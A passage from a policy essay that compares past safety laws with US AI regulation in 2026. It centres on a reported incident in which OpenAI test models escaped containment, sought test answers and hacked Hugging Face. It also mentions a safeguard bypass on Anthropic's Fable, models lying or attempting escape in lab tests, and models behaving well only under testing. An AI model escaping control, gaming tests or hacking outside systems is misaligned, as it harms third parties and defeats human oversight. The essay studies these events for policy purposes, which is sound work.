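*History of Federal Regulation* makes a stronger case against the Delaney clause, which barred the FDA from approving any color additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. The agency had to ban substances that harmed rats only at hundreds or thousands of times the amount a person would eat. The clause dates from the 1950s and 1960, long before the outbreaks that led to the modern rules on bacteria. The most obvious overreaction in food law therefore came from a general fear of chemicals rather than from the poisonings. After the poisonings, Congress and the department usually did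 too little, or required inspections and then did not fund them.

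## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the bills that followed

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody died. Two members of Congress proposed a law the day after OpenAI admitted its part, and others later proposed stricter ones. By December 6, Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The strongest federal action against an AI company in 2026 relied on export controls and came in June, a month before the incident.

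### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. The intruder had taken tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and reached some internal databases and credentials. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, the company saw no sign of tampering with its public models and data. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

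On July 21 OpenAI said that the intruder was a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released widely on July 9, and a more capable unreleased model. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills, and it said they had been looking for the answers to the test. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) cites a Reuters report of July 29 that the models had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

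The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that this duty would not have applied to the Hugging Face incident, because it caused no physical harm and "serious harm to property" seems to mean damage to physical objects. The European Commission has acknowledged the mismatch in its guidelines for makers of AI models.

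### Rogue models or a careless company?

Some AI safety researchers called the break-in a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident that alerts people to a greater danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, stressed in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that no human was in the loop and that nobody had intended the harm. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, renewed the group's call for an international ban on developing it.

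Many security specialists blamed OpenAI, which had deliberately run the test with its models' safeguards reduced. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Branch, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called it a foreseeable result of the company's own choices. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI's account made the company's failure sound like proof of how powerful its models were. She does not think the company staged the break-in for publicity.

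The two explanations are compatible, since a careful company would probably have contained the models and a less capable model would probably not have reached Hugging Face. Hugging Face described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" five days before OpenAI came forward, so the claim that the models worked without human direction does not depend on OpenAI's word. How hard it was for them to get out of the test environment is less certain, because that account comes from OpenAI.

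The best remedy depends partly on what caused the incident. Giving officials the power to shut down a dangerous model makes most sense if the models were the problem. Klonick argued that OpenAI's conduct called for outside audits, mandatory incident reports and liability for harm to third parties. She and Peter Wallich, a former official of Britain's AI Security Institute, pointed out that most AI rules do not cover models a company uses only internally.

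### The rules before July

Several states had acted before the incident. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report certain incidents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as filling a void left by Congress. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Global Relay's *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026) reported on July 10 that Illinois had adopted the strongest state framework so far.

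The Trump administration, by contrast, had rescinded President Biden's 2023 order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the administration's strategy as removing regulation to beat China in AI.

The administration became more cautious in April 2026, when Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, introduced Mythos, a model whose ability to find security weaknesses alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that the order gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. The order ruled out any "mandatory government licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

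Days later, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the more restricted public version of Mythos, the government put export controls on both models. Anthropic had to disable them for everyone, including its own employees. Export rules can treat access by a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which may explain why blocking customers abroad wasn't enough. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. In the same period officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company released it widely only after talks about the model's safeguards.

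The government had no general legal power to review models before release, but its use of export controls gave companies a strong reason to cooperate. The administration denies that it runs a licensing system. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein called the controls a de facto kill switch with serious due-process problems. The Department of Agriculture had also used an old law in a new way for its 1994 *E. coli* ban, but it published its interpretation and won in court. The government has published no comparable standard for when an AI model is too dangerous to release.

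### Bills in the summer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, before the break-in. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

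The draft's reporting rules were partly suited to an incident like the one in July. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas the California and New York laws did. But the draft left out a case those laws covered, in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

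On July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's main requirements were risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, and they increased with the size of the developer. It was also meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards.

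*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress. Its author had written about the draft two days earlier and had not expected it to move soon. The break-in may have hurried the sponsors, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and they had settled most of the text before it happened.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, unveiled a more direct response, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 22. It covered companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and models trained with at least $100 million of computing. Companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, reported that the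 bill would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

The incident then began to influence the older bill, the FRONTIER Act. Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a cosponsor, wanted to add provisions on containing models and get a committee vote in September, according to an August 24 report (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But as of September 17, none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

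Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI initially called for regulation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called the models' autonomy "quite mind-blowing". His main complaint was that the safeguards on American models had stopped his staff from using them to analyze the attack, so they had used a Chinese model instead. Hugging Face, which had lost data and credentials, wanted fewer restrictions on AI models, unlike the parents who wrote to President Roosevelt in 1937 after losing children and asked for a stronger law.

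### OpenAI asks for rules

OpenAI changed its position within two months. On September 9 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists the main requests:

- common protocols for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
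- monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
- safety evaluations that a model must pass before deployment

The request for written notice closely matched what had gone wrong in July. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including one to protect children who use chatbots, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of them the day before. Lehane hoped Congress would later adopt the state laws as a national baseline. Stanciuc cautioned that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI had the money to meet these requirements, but smaller rivals might have struggled, so its request also fits the capture account.

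In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Campaigners wanted the government to write the standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders, dated September 16, whose signers included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. It cited a "wave" of AI incidents that summer and whistleblowers' accounts, and asked for binding standards, mandatory audits and no weakening of state laws. Senator Adam Schiff of California made a similar appeal in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026),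 pointing to cases in which developers had lost control of AI agents. By the autumn, supporters of legislation were citing a series of incidents, not only the one at Hugging Face.

### What the White House asked of companies

The administration chose an agreement with the companies over a law. On September 29 the president signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and his administration announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

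On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first action concerned Anthropic. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications. The Force responded by instructing all AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior, which Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over them. The Force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

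The Force adopted a charter on October 15 that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and did not discuss new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs was to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches and other problems.

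In December the Force set dates for the accord's commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them for the six companies that had signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By then it should also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

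All of this remained voluntary, and the auditors had no deadline. A company that broke its promises might still face consequences. The Federal Trade Commission, led by Force vice chair Andrew Ferguson, can pursue businesses for deceiving consumers, and the government could use export controls again.

### The bills of November and December

By early December members of Congress had written stricter bills than those of July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger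 state laws, although the June draft would have done so for three years.

| | White House accord | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Voluntary pledges | Bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who checks the models? | Auditors hired by the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government block a release? | Only through other powers, such as export controls | Yes | Yes, and every release needs approval | Yes |

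The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, much as the 1962 drug law did for drugs. Hashim and colleagues thought this requirement would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing. The revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive of the three and set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act came closest to addressing the July break-in. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill would also let regulators limit how quickly companies increase their models' capabilities, which has more to do with fears about AI that improves itself than with the break-in. Jacobs tied the bill to the summer's events, saying that companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments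 and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, and most of it would not take effect for 18 months. Obernolte had not joined Trahan's revised bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. In 1966 the car-safety bill became stricter without losing support in either party.

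The bills also have little time, because any that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, so the sponsors can try again with more votes, but they will need the president's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

By December, four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, the incident had not produced a statute. It still could. Congress passed the 1962 drug law less than three months after the *Washington Post* story about thalidomide, but took about eight months to pass the 1938 law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

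### Earlier AI harms

Other AI harms had already led to laws and investigations. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, who had talked with ChatGPT for months. That September the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to hand over information about their chatbots, and parents testified to the Senate.

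In October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. The law also lets injured families sue. A state senator had introduced the bill in January, before Raine's death. California had a pending bill, sympathetic victims and a product to blame, much as Congress did in 1938.

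In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, British and European regulators opened investigations, and X restricted the feature. Britain brought into force a law Parliament had passed in 2025 that made creating such images a crime. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 already banned publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate responded to the Grok images by passing a bill that would let victims sue.

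AI-assisted fraud, by contrast, mostly causes harm spread across many victims, with no single event to represent them. As of August 2026, a bill to ban the use of AI to impersonate people for fraud had been introduced but had not advanced, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Mythos is the odd case because it had not injured anyone when the government reacted to what it could do. The government issued the June order and, within days, the export controls, which stopped two commercial products more abruptly than any measure after the break-in. National security officials could act on a forecast partly because they already had the power, whereas Congress would have had to pass a law.

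### The first major AI incident

Whether the Hugging Face break-in was the first major AI incident depends on what counts as major. The chatbot suicides and Grok's abusive images came earlier, and both involved identifiable victims. The suicides were graver than the break-in, and the images harmed far more people. But the suicides involved chatbots' conversations with their users, and the images were made because people asked for them.

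The Hugging Face incident was the first major case of frontier models attacking an outside organization without a person choosing the target. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Anthropic's model did most of the hacking, but state-backed Chinese hackers picked the victims. The Hugging Face incident deserves to be called the first major loss-of-control incident, even if OpenAI's negligence made it possible, but not the first major AI disaster, because nobody was physically hurt and the known victims were businesses.

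## What the historical cases suggest for a serious AI incident

An AI incident that killed people would put far more pressure on governments than the Hugging Face break-in did. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much to count on that pressure. Some expect a crisis to make strong rules possible. Others think the public would draw the wrong lesson from it, or that the first serious failure might be too large to recover from. Others fear that legislators would overreact and stop useful work. The drug, car and food cases partly test these claims.

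### Planning for a crisis

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for using a crisis well. They argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States sees no reason to restrain its own companies by treaty, China will not let outsiders inspect its models, and most other governments want access to AI more than control over it. They think a crisis could briefly make inaction worse for governments than cooperation. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before a crisis.

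Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises. The financial crash of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then set up the Financial Stability Board and agreed stricter capital rules for banks. In May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but little international agreement followed, because no international body had authority over the problem. COVID-19 led to even less, partly because governments disputed its origin. They conclude that a crisis does most to produce international agreement when it harms all the major powers, its cause is clear, the necessary institutions already exist, and somebody has the authority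 to act quickly.

The Chernobyl accident fits this argument well. Within five months of the explosion in 1986, governments on both sides of the Cold War had adopted binding conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond to them. They negotiated through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The 1962 drug law fits too, because the FDA was already reviewing drugs before it passed.

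But the 1966 car law shows that a government doesn't need an existing agency to respond to a crisis. Congress created a new one without settling whether the Corvair was dangerous. Wilkinson and colleagues are also too confident that crises frequently produce "governance of some kind", because disasters and reform are only weakly linked in the studies of many countries and cities.

Under those conditions, the Hugging Face incident was unlikely to make an international agreement possible, because its known victims were a few businesses and China suffered no known harm.

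### The case against waiting for a warning shot

Kahn and Forlini reported in *Fortune* that some AI security experts had expected it to take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to force governments to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the race to build superintelligent AI, advise against relying on such an event. They explain why in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

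One reason is that people get used to small failures. Around 2010, some people reportedly predicted that the world would take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the public paid little attention. Each behavior first appeared in its least worrying form, and later cases were no longer news. Similarly, tens of thousands of road deaths a year did not lead Congress to regulate car design until 1966.

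Repeated failures can also build support for a law, as the food outbreaks of 2006 to 2010 did. Investigators could usually name the product and the company behind those outbreaks, which also cost other companies money. After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own records and found three similar incidents, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on why the break-in caught the public's attention. More such cases could make the danger harder to dismiss or make it seem routine.

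Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might blame bad users and say they must hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. The argument over July's break-in has already partly followed this pattern. Klonick, writing in *Lawfare*, called OpenAI's response an example of "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's word for warnings about a technology that also advertise its power.

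The lesson people draw from a disaster has often depended on who had a proposal ready. Prosecutors treated the jake epidemic as a crime by bootleggers, and nobody had a drug bill to offer instead. Kefauver already had a bill when the thalidomide disaster became known, and the disaster became a reason to require proof that drugs work. Yudkowsky and Soares give a harsher example from 2001, when officials who already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government used the September 11 attacks to argue for it, although the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan. They think prepared politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence.

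Their last reason is that a superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. No historical case can test this, because a legislature survived every disaster that led to a law. Even if patients had drunk every bottle of Elixir Sulfanilamide, the amount Massengill made would have limited the deaths. The claim depends on whether weaker AI systems will fail visibly before stronger ones become dangerous. The July break-in is some evidence that they will, but it cannot show that anyone will act in time.

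The essayist Gwern objects to the term "warning shot", calling it "viciously circular". People say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot, but they count an event as one only if it convinces them. Governments could avoid this by deciding in advance which events would trigger a response. Wilkinson and colleagues propose such "red lines", for example on AI-enabled biological weapons.

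David Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks that drugs and cars are the wrong comparison. In *Warning Shots: A Theory*, he argues that politicians in earlier cases could wait for a disaster before acting because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. He expects leaders who understand this to treat AI like a possible war, and notes that governments recognized the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one.

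The nuclear example is better evidence that a danger gets governments' attention than that it leads them to agree. Fear of the bomb first led governments to build it, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 support Krueger's argument better, because officials acted before the models had injured anyone, but they used a power they already had. The argument may explain why an administration would act early, but it does not yet explain how Congress would pass a lasting law.

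### The fear of a nuclear-style backlash

A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, raises the opposite worry, that a single disaster could turn the public against AI as accidents turned it against nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984. The article cites estimates that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident was associated with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build plants after Chernobyl.

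These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the accidents, since American utilities had been canceling reactors before 1979. Nuclear power was also easier to give up than most technologies because a utility could build a coal or gas plant instead, while patients had no substitute for medicines as a whole. After thalidomide, companies introduced fewer new drugs, which harmed patients, but the industry kept growing and FDA approval became a reason to trust its products.

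A backlash can also fall on one company. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis in December 2024, 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, while Cruise's competitor Waymo kept expanding. The historical cases give more reason to expect costly rules than a complete halt, but nuclear power suggests that a halt is a greater risk for AI uses that people can easily replace.

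### Would drug-style approval work for AI models?

The idea behind the MONITOR Act's approval requirement had already reached the White House by May 2026, when *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed reports that the administration planned to vet models before release.

Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, examined approval regulation for AI in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and then in greater detail in *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024). *An FDA for AI?* defines approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to reject a product based on the results. Each part strengthens the other. A company tests more carefully when the regulator's standard is higher than its own, and it tries to keep the regulator's trust because it will soon submit another product.

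They list six conditions that make this work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product and the companies, reliable tests exist, the regulator can see that companies carry out the tests, it can detect secret development, and the industry is small and organized enough to oversee. The table groups these conditions and the regulator's own capacity under four headings.

| Condition | New drugs | Frontier models |
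|---|---|---|
| A discrete product | Yes, a molecule that stays the same | Partly, because developers and customers can alter a model after its release |
| A test that predicts harm | Mostly, through controlled trials on large groups | Weakly, because tests may miss harms that nobody has imagined |
| A choke point before sale | Yes, and doctors and insurers reinforce it | Partly, for models that large companies run on their own computers |
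| A capable agency | Yes, though the FDA has lost staff | Not yet, since no agency has a general power to approve models |

Models partly meet the first condition, because a regulator can define a version of a model and require a new review after major changes. Deciding which changes count as major is harder. Extra training, or software that lets a model use other tools, can give it abilities that the reviewers never tested. Findings about one version may also not apply to the next, whereas doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug.

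Testing is the most serious problem. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true risk for similar patients is probably below one in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule. The same limit would apply to an AI model that completed 3,000 test runs without a dangerous action. If customers then used the model a million times a day, there could still be up to 1,000 dangerous actions daily. The limit would also hold only if the test runs resembled real use, and Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that training could teach a model to behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. They compare the search for dangerous behavior to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

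The choke point looks stronger, because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models and training needs large data centers, whose owners can see the work. A delay would also hurt companies quickly. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, argued in June 2026 that laboratories earn most of their profit on a model in the few months after its release, before rivals catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). Drug companies agreed to pay fees for reviewers when slow approval was costing them sales, and AI companies might do the same, though they would also have a strong reason to press for easy approvals.

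Building a capable agency would take time. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the United States employs more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the studies they promise. Companies owed 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 five years later. But the FDA's review staff was also tiny when thalidomide arrived, and drug approval took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out requiring approval for AI, but they think governments could learn from lighter rules first. They admit that this is little comfort if the first serious harm is catastrophic.

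Ball would regulate companies instead of products. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he worried about locking in a bad system. According to a summary of his views, *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, he prefers to supervise AI companies the way banks are supervised, because AI products change constantly, and to choose which companies to regulate by their research spending. The food cases partly support this, since the hazard-control plans that meat plants write for themselves suit a process that changes from day to day. But in *Supreme Beef*, the regulator could check a company's process and could not close the company for bad results. Ball's approach would need to give the regulator clear power to stop a company whose models fail.

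### Steamboats and California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. It would have required developers to assess the risks and be able to shut the models down. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, compares the bill with early laws on new technologies.

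Lindsey mainly objects that the bill measured what went into a model instead of what the model could do. He likens this to the 1906 drug law, which checked labels but not effects. He cites a projection that the price of reaching the bill's limit on calculations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, so the bill's dollar limit would have exempted increasingly powerful models. The regulator could have changed the limit on calculations but not the one in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act sets a similar dollar limit, so it could have the same problem.

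His steamboat history is more instructive. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. Congress passed a safety law that July, but the law let local judges appoint the inspectors and did not define a safe boiler. In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned near New York with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later that required pressure tests for boilers and licenses for pilots and engineers. Local officials still enforced it unevenly. In April 1865 the overloaded *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and probably killed more than 1,700 people. Congress did not create a national inspection service with power over passenger numbers until 1871.

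The deadliest steamboat wreck had the slowest response, partly because it happened in the same month as the end of the Civil War and Lincoln's assassination. Lindsey concludes that AI law needs precise technical standards, a central regulator and rules on use as well as design. The steamboat history supports all three, but the car-safety agency had precise standards and central authority and still nearly stopped writing demanding rules. Lindsey also uses the 1906 meat law to warn against industry influence on a regulatory board, but this comparison is less convincing because federal inspectors could still condemn the packers' meat.

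### Four differences from drugs and cars

Investigators could usually find the product responsible for a poisoning, and a court or legislature could then act without knowing how it caused the harm. It took until 2010 for scientists to identify the protein through which thalidomide harms a fetus. With AI, even finding the product may be difficult. Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward, and another developer might have stayed silent.

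Explaining why an AI system failed is harder still. After a fire killed three astronauts in Apollo 1, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace a model's bad behavior to its cause in this way, and instead retrain the model until the behavior becomes rare. But software keeps detailed records of what it did, so if investigators get those records in time, establishing that an AI system caused the harm may be easier than it is for a drug.

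Software can spread harm faster than a drug or a car, but it can also be stopped faster. WannaCry spread worldwide in a day, while the FDA had weeks to collect bottles of elixir. Yet one researcher stopped WannaCry by the same evening by registering a web address that the program checked, and Anthropic disabled two models for every customer in June 2026. Companies can stop a model they host much faster than they can recall a tire. Laws take much longer to have an effect. Congress passed the 1962 drug law quickly, but applying it took years, and a rule on an AI model could be obsolete before it takes effect.

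Production abroad weakens any national law, as it did when children in the Gambia died from Indian syrup. Customs officers can stop a shipment of medicine, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs, because the harm can spread further. They also found a hopeful precedent in European drug regulators, who moved toward the stricter American standard, although many people expect countries to compete by weakening their rules. Limits on computing power help only while dangerous models need a lot of it. Lindsey cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 3 percent of the calculations in SB 1047's threshold.

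A rule that applies only at the point of sale would also have missed the July break-in. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, stressed that the models escaped during internal testing. Drug law had the same gap until 1962, when Congress responded to Merrell's mass distribution of thalidomide by letting the FDA control trials as well as sales. An equivalent AI law would require developers to notify a regulator before testing a model that might be dangerous, and to follow minimum rules for containing it. The case for this is stronger than it was for drugs, because an unapproved drug stays where it is stored, while a thief could copy a model or the model could act by itself.

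### What governments can prepare

The contrast between thalidomide and the jake epidemic suggests that having a law already drafted is the preparation with the best historical support. Sponsors should also ask whether their text would prevent the harm they fear. The drug bill pending in 1937 did not require review before sale, and Congress had to add that requirement after the elixir deaths. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting texts in separable parts, so that legislators can use the parts that fit the event. Their example is an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (refrigerant gases that warm the climate), which was drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016. After the Firestone tire failures, Congress passed a law without an existing draft, but its sections on standards were modest.

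Just Security called for a central system for reporting AI incidents. The history of thalidomide supports this, since doctors in different cities were seeing the same rare birth defect before anyone connected the cases. The system must cover near misses and internal tests, or it would miss cases like the one in July. It also needs penalties for omissions like those in Cruise's first reports. Collecting reports is not enough, since NHTSA had years of early-warning data from car companies and still did not act on General Motors' faulty ignition switches.

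Investigators need to be in place before the event, with the power to obtain evidence. In 1937 the FDA already had inspectors to send after the elixir. In the jake case, prosecutors made a deal with the manufacturers before the FDA had found evidence of who mixed the poison. The FDA's delay in asking Merrell for its full list of doctors also shows the risk of waiting. After an AI incident, investigators would need the records of the model's actions and the company's test results before anyone deleted them. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest building rapid-response teams from the national AI security institutes, rehearsing with them, and giving governments emergency powers that start under defined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

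Review clauses would make legislators return to a law on a fixed date instead of waiting for another accident. The steamboat law of 1838 had obvious faults, but Congress did not replace it until 1852, after more people had died. Rules can also outlast their purpose. In 1865 Britain's Parliament limited steam vehicles to two miles an hour in towns and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. The rules were meant for engines of 12 to 14 tons, but they applied to light cars until 1896.

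The five-year renewal of drug company fees is a better model, because it gave Congress an occasion to strengthen the FDA after Vioxx. But it also gives companies a regular chance to ask for weaker rules, and the agency would lose its reviewers if Congress missed the deadline. An AI law could avoid the risk of a missed deadline by requiring Congress to vote on the law's thresholds every few years, and by continuing the existing rules and their enforcement funding if Congress fails to act.
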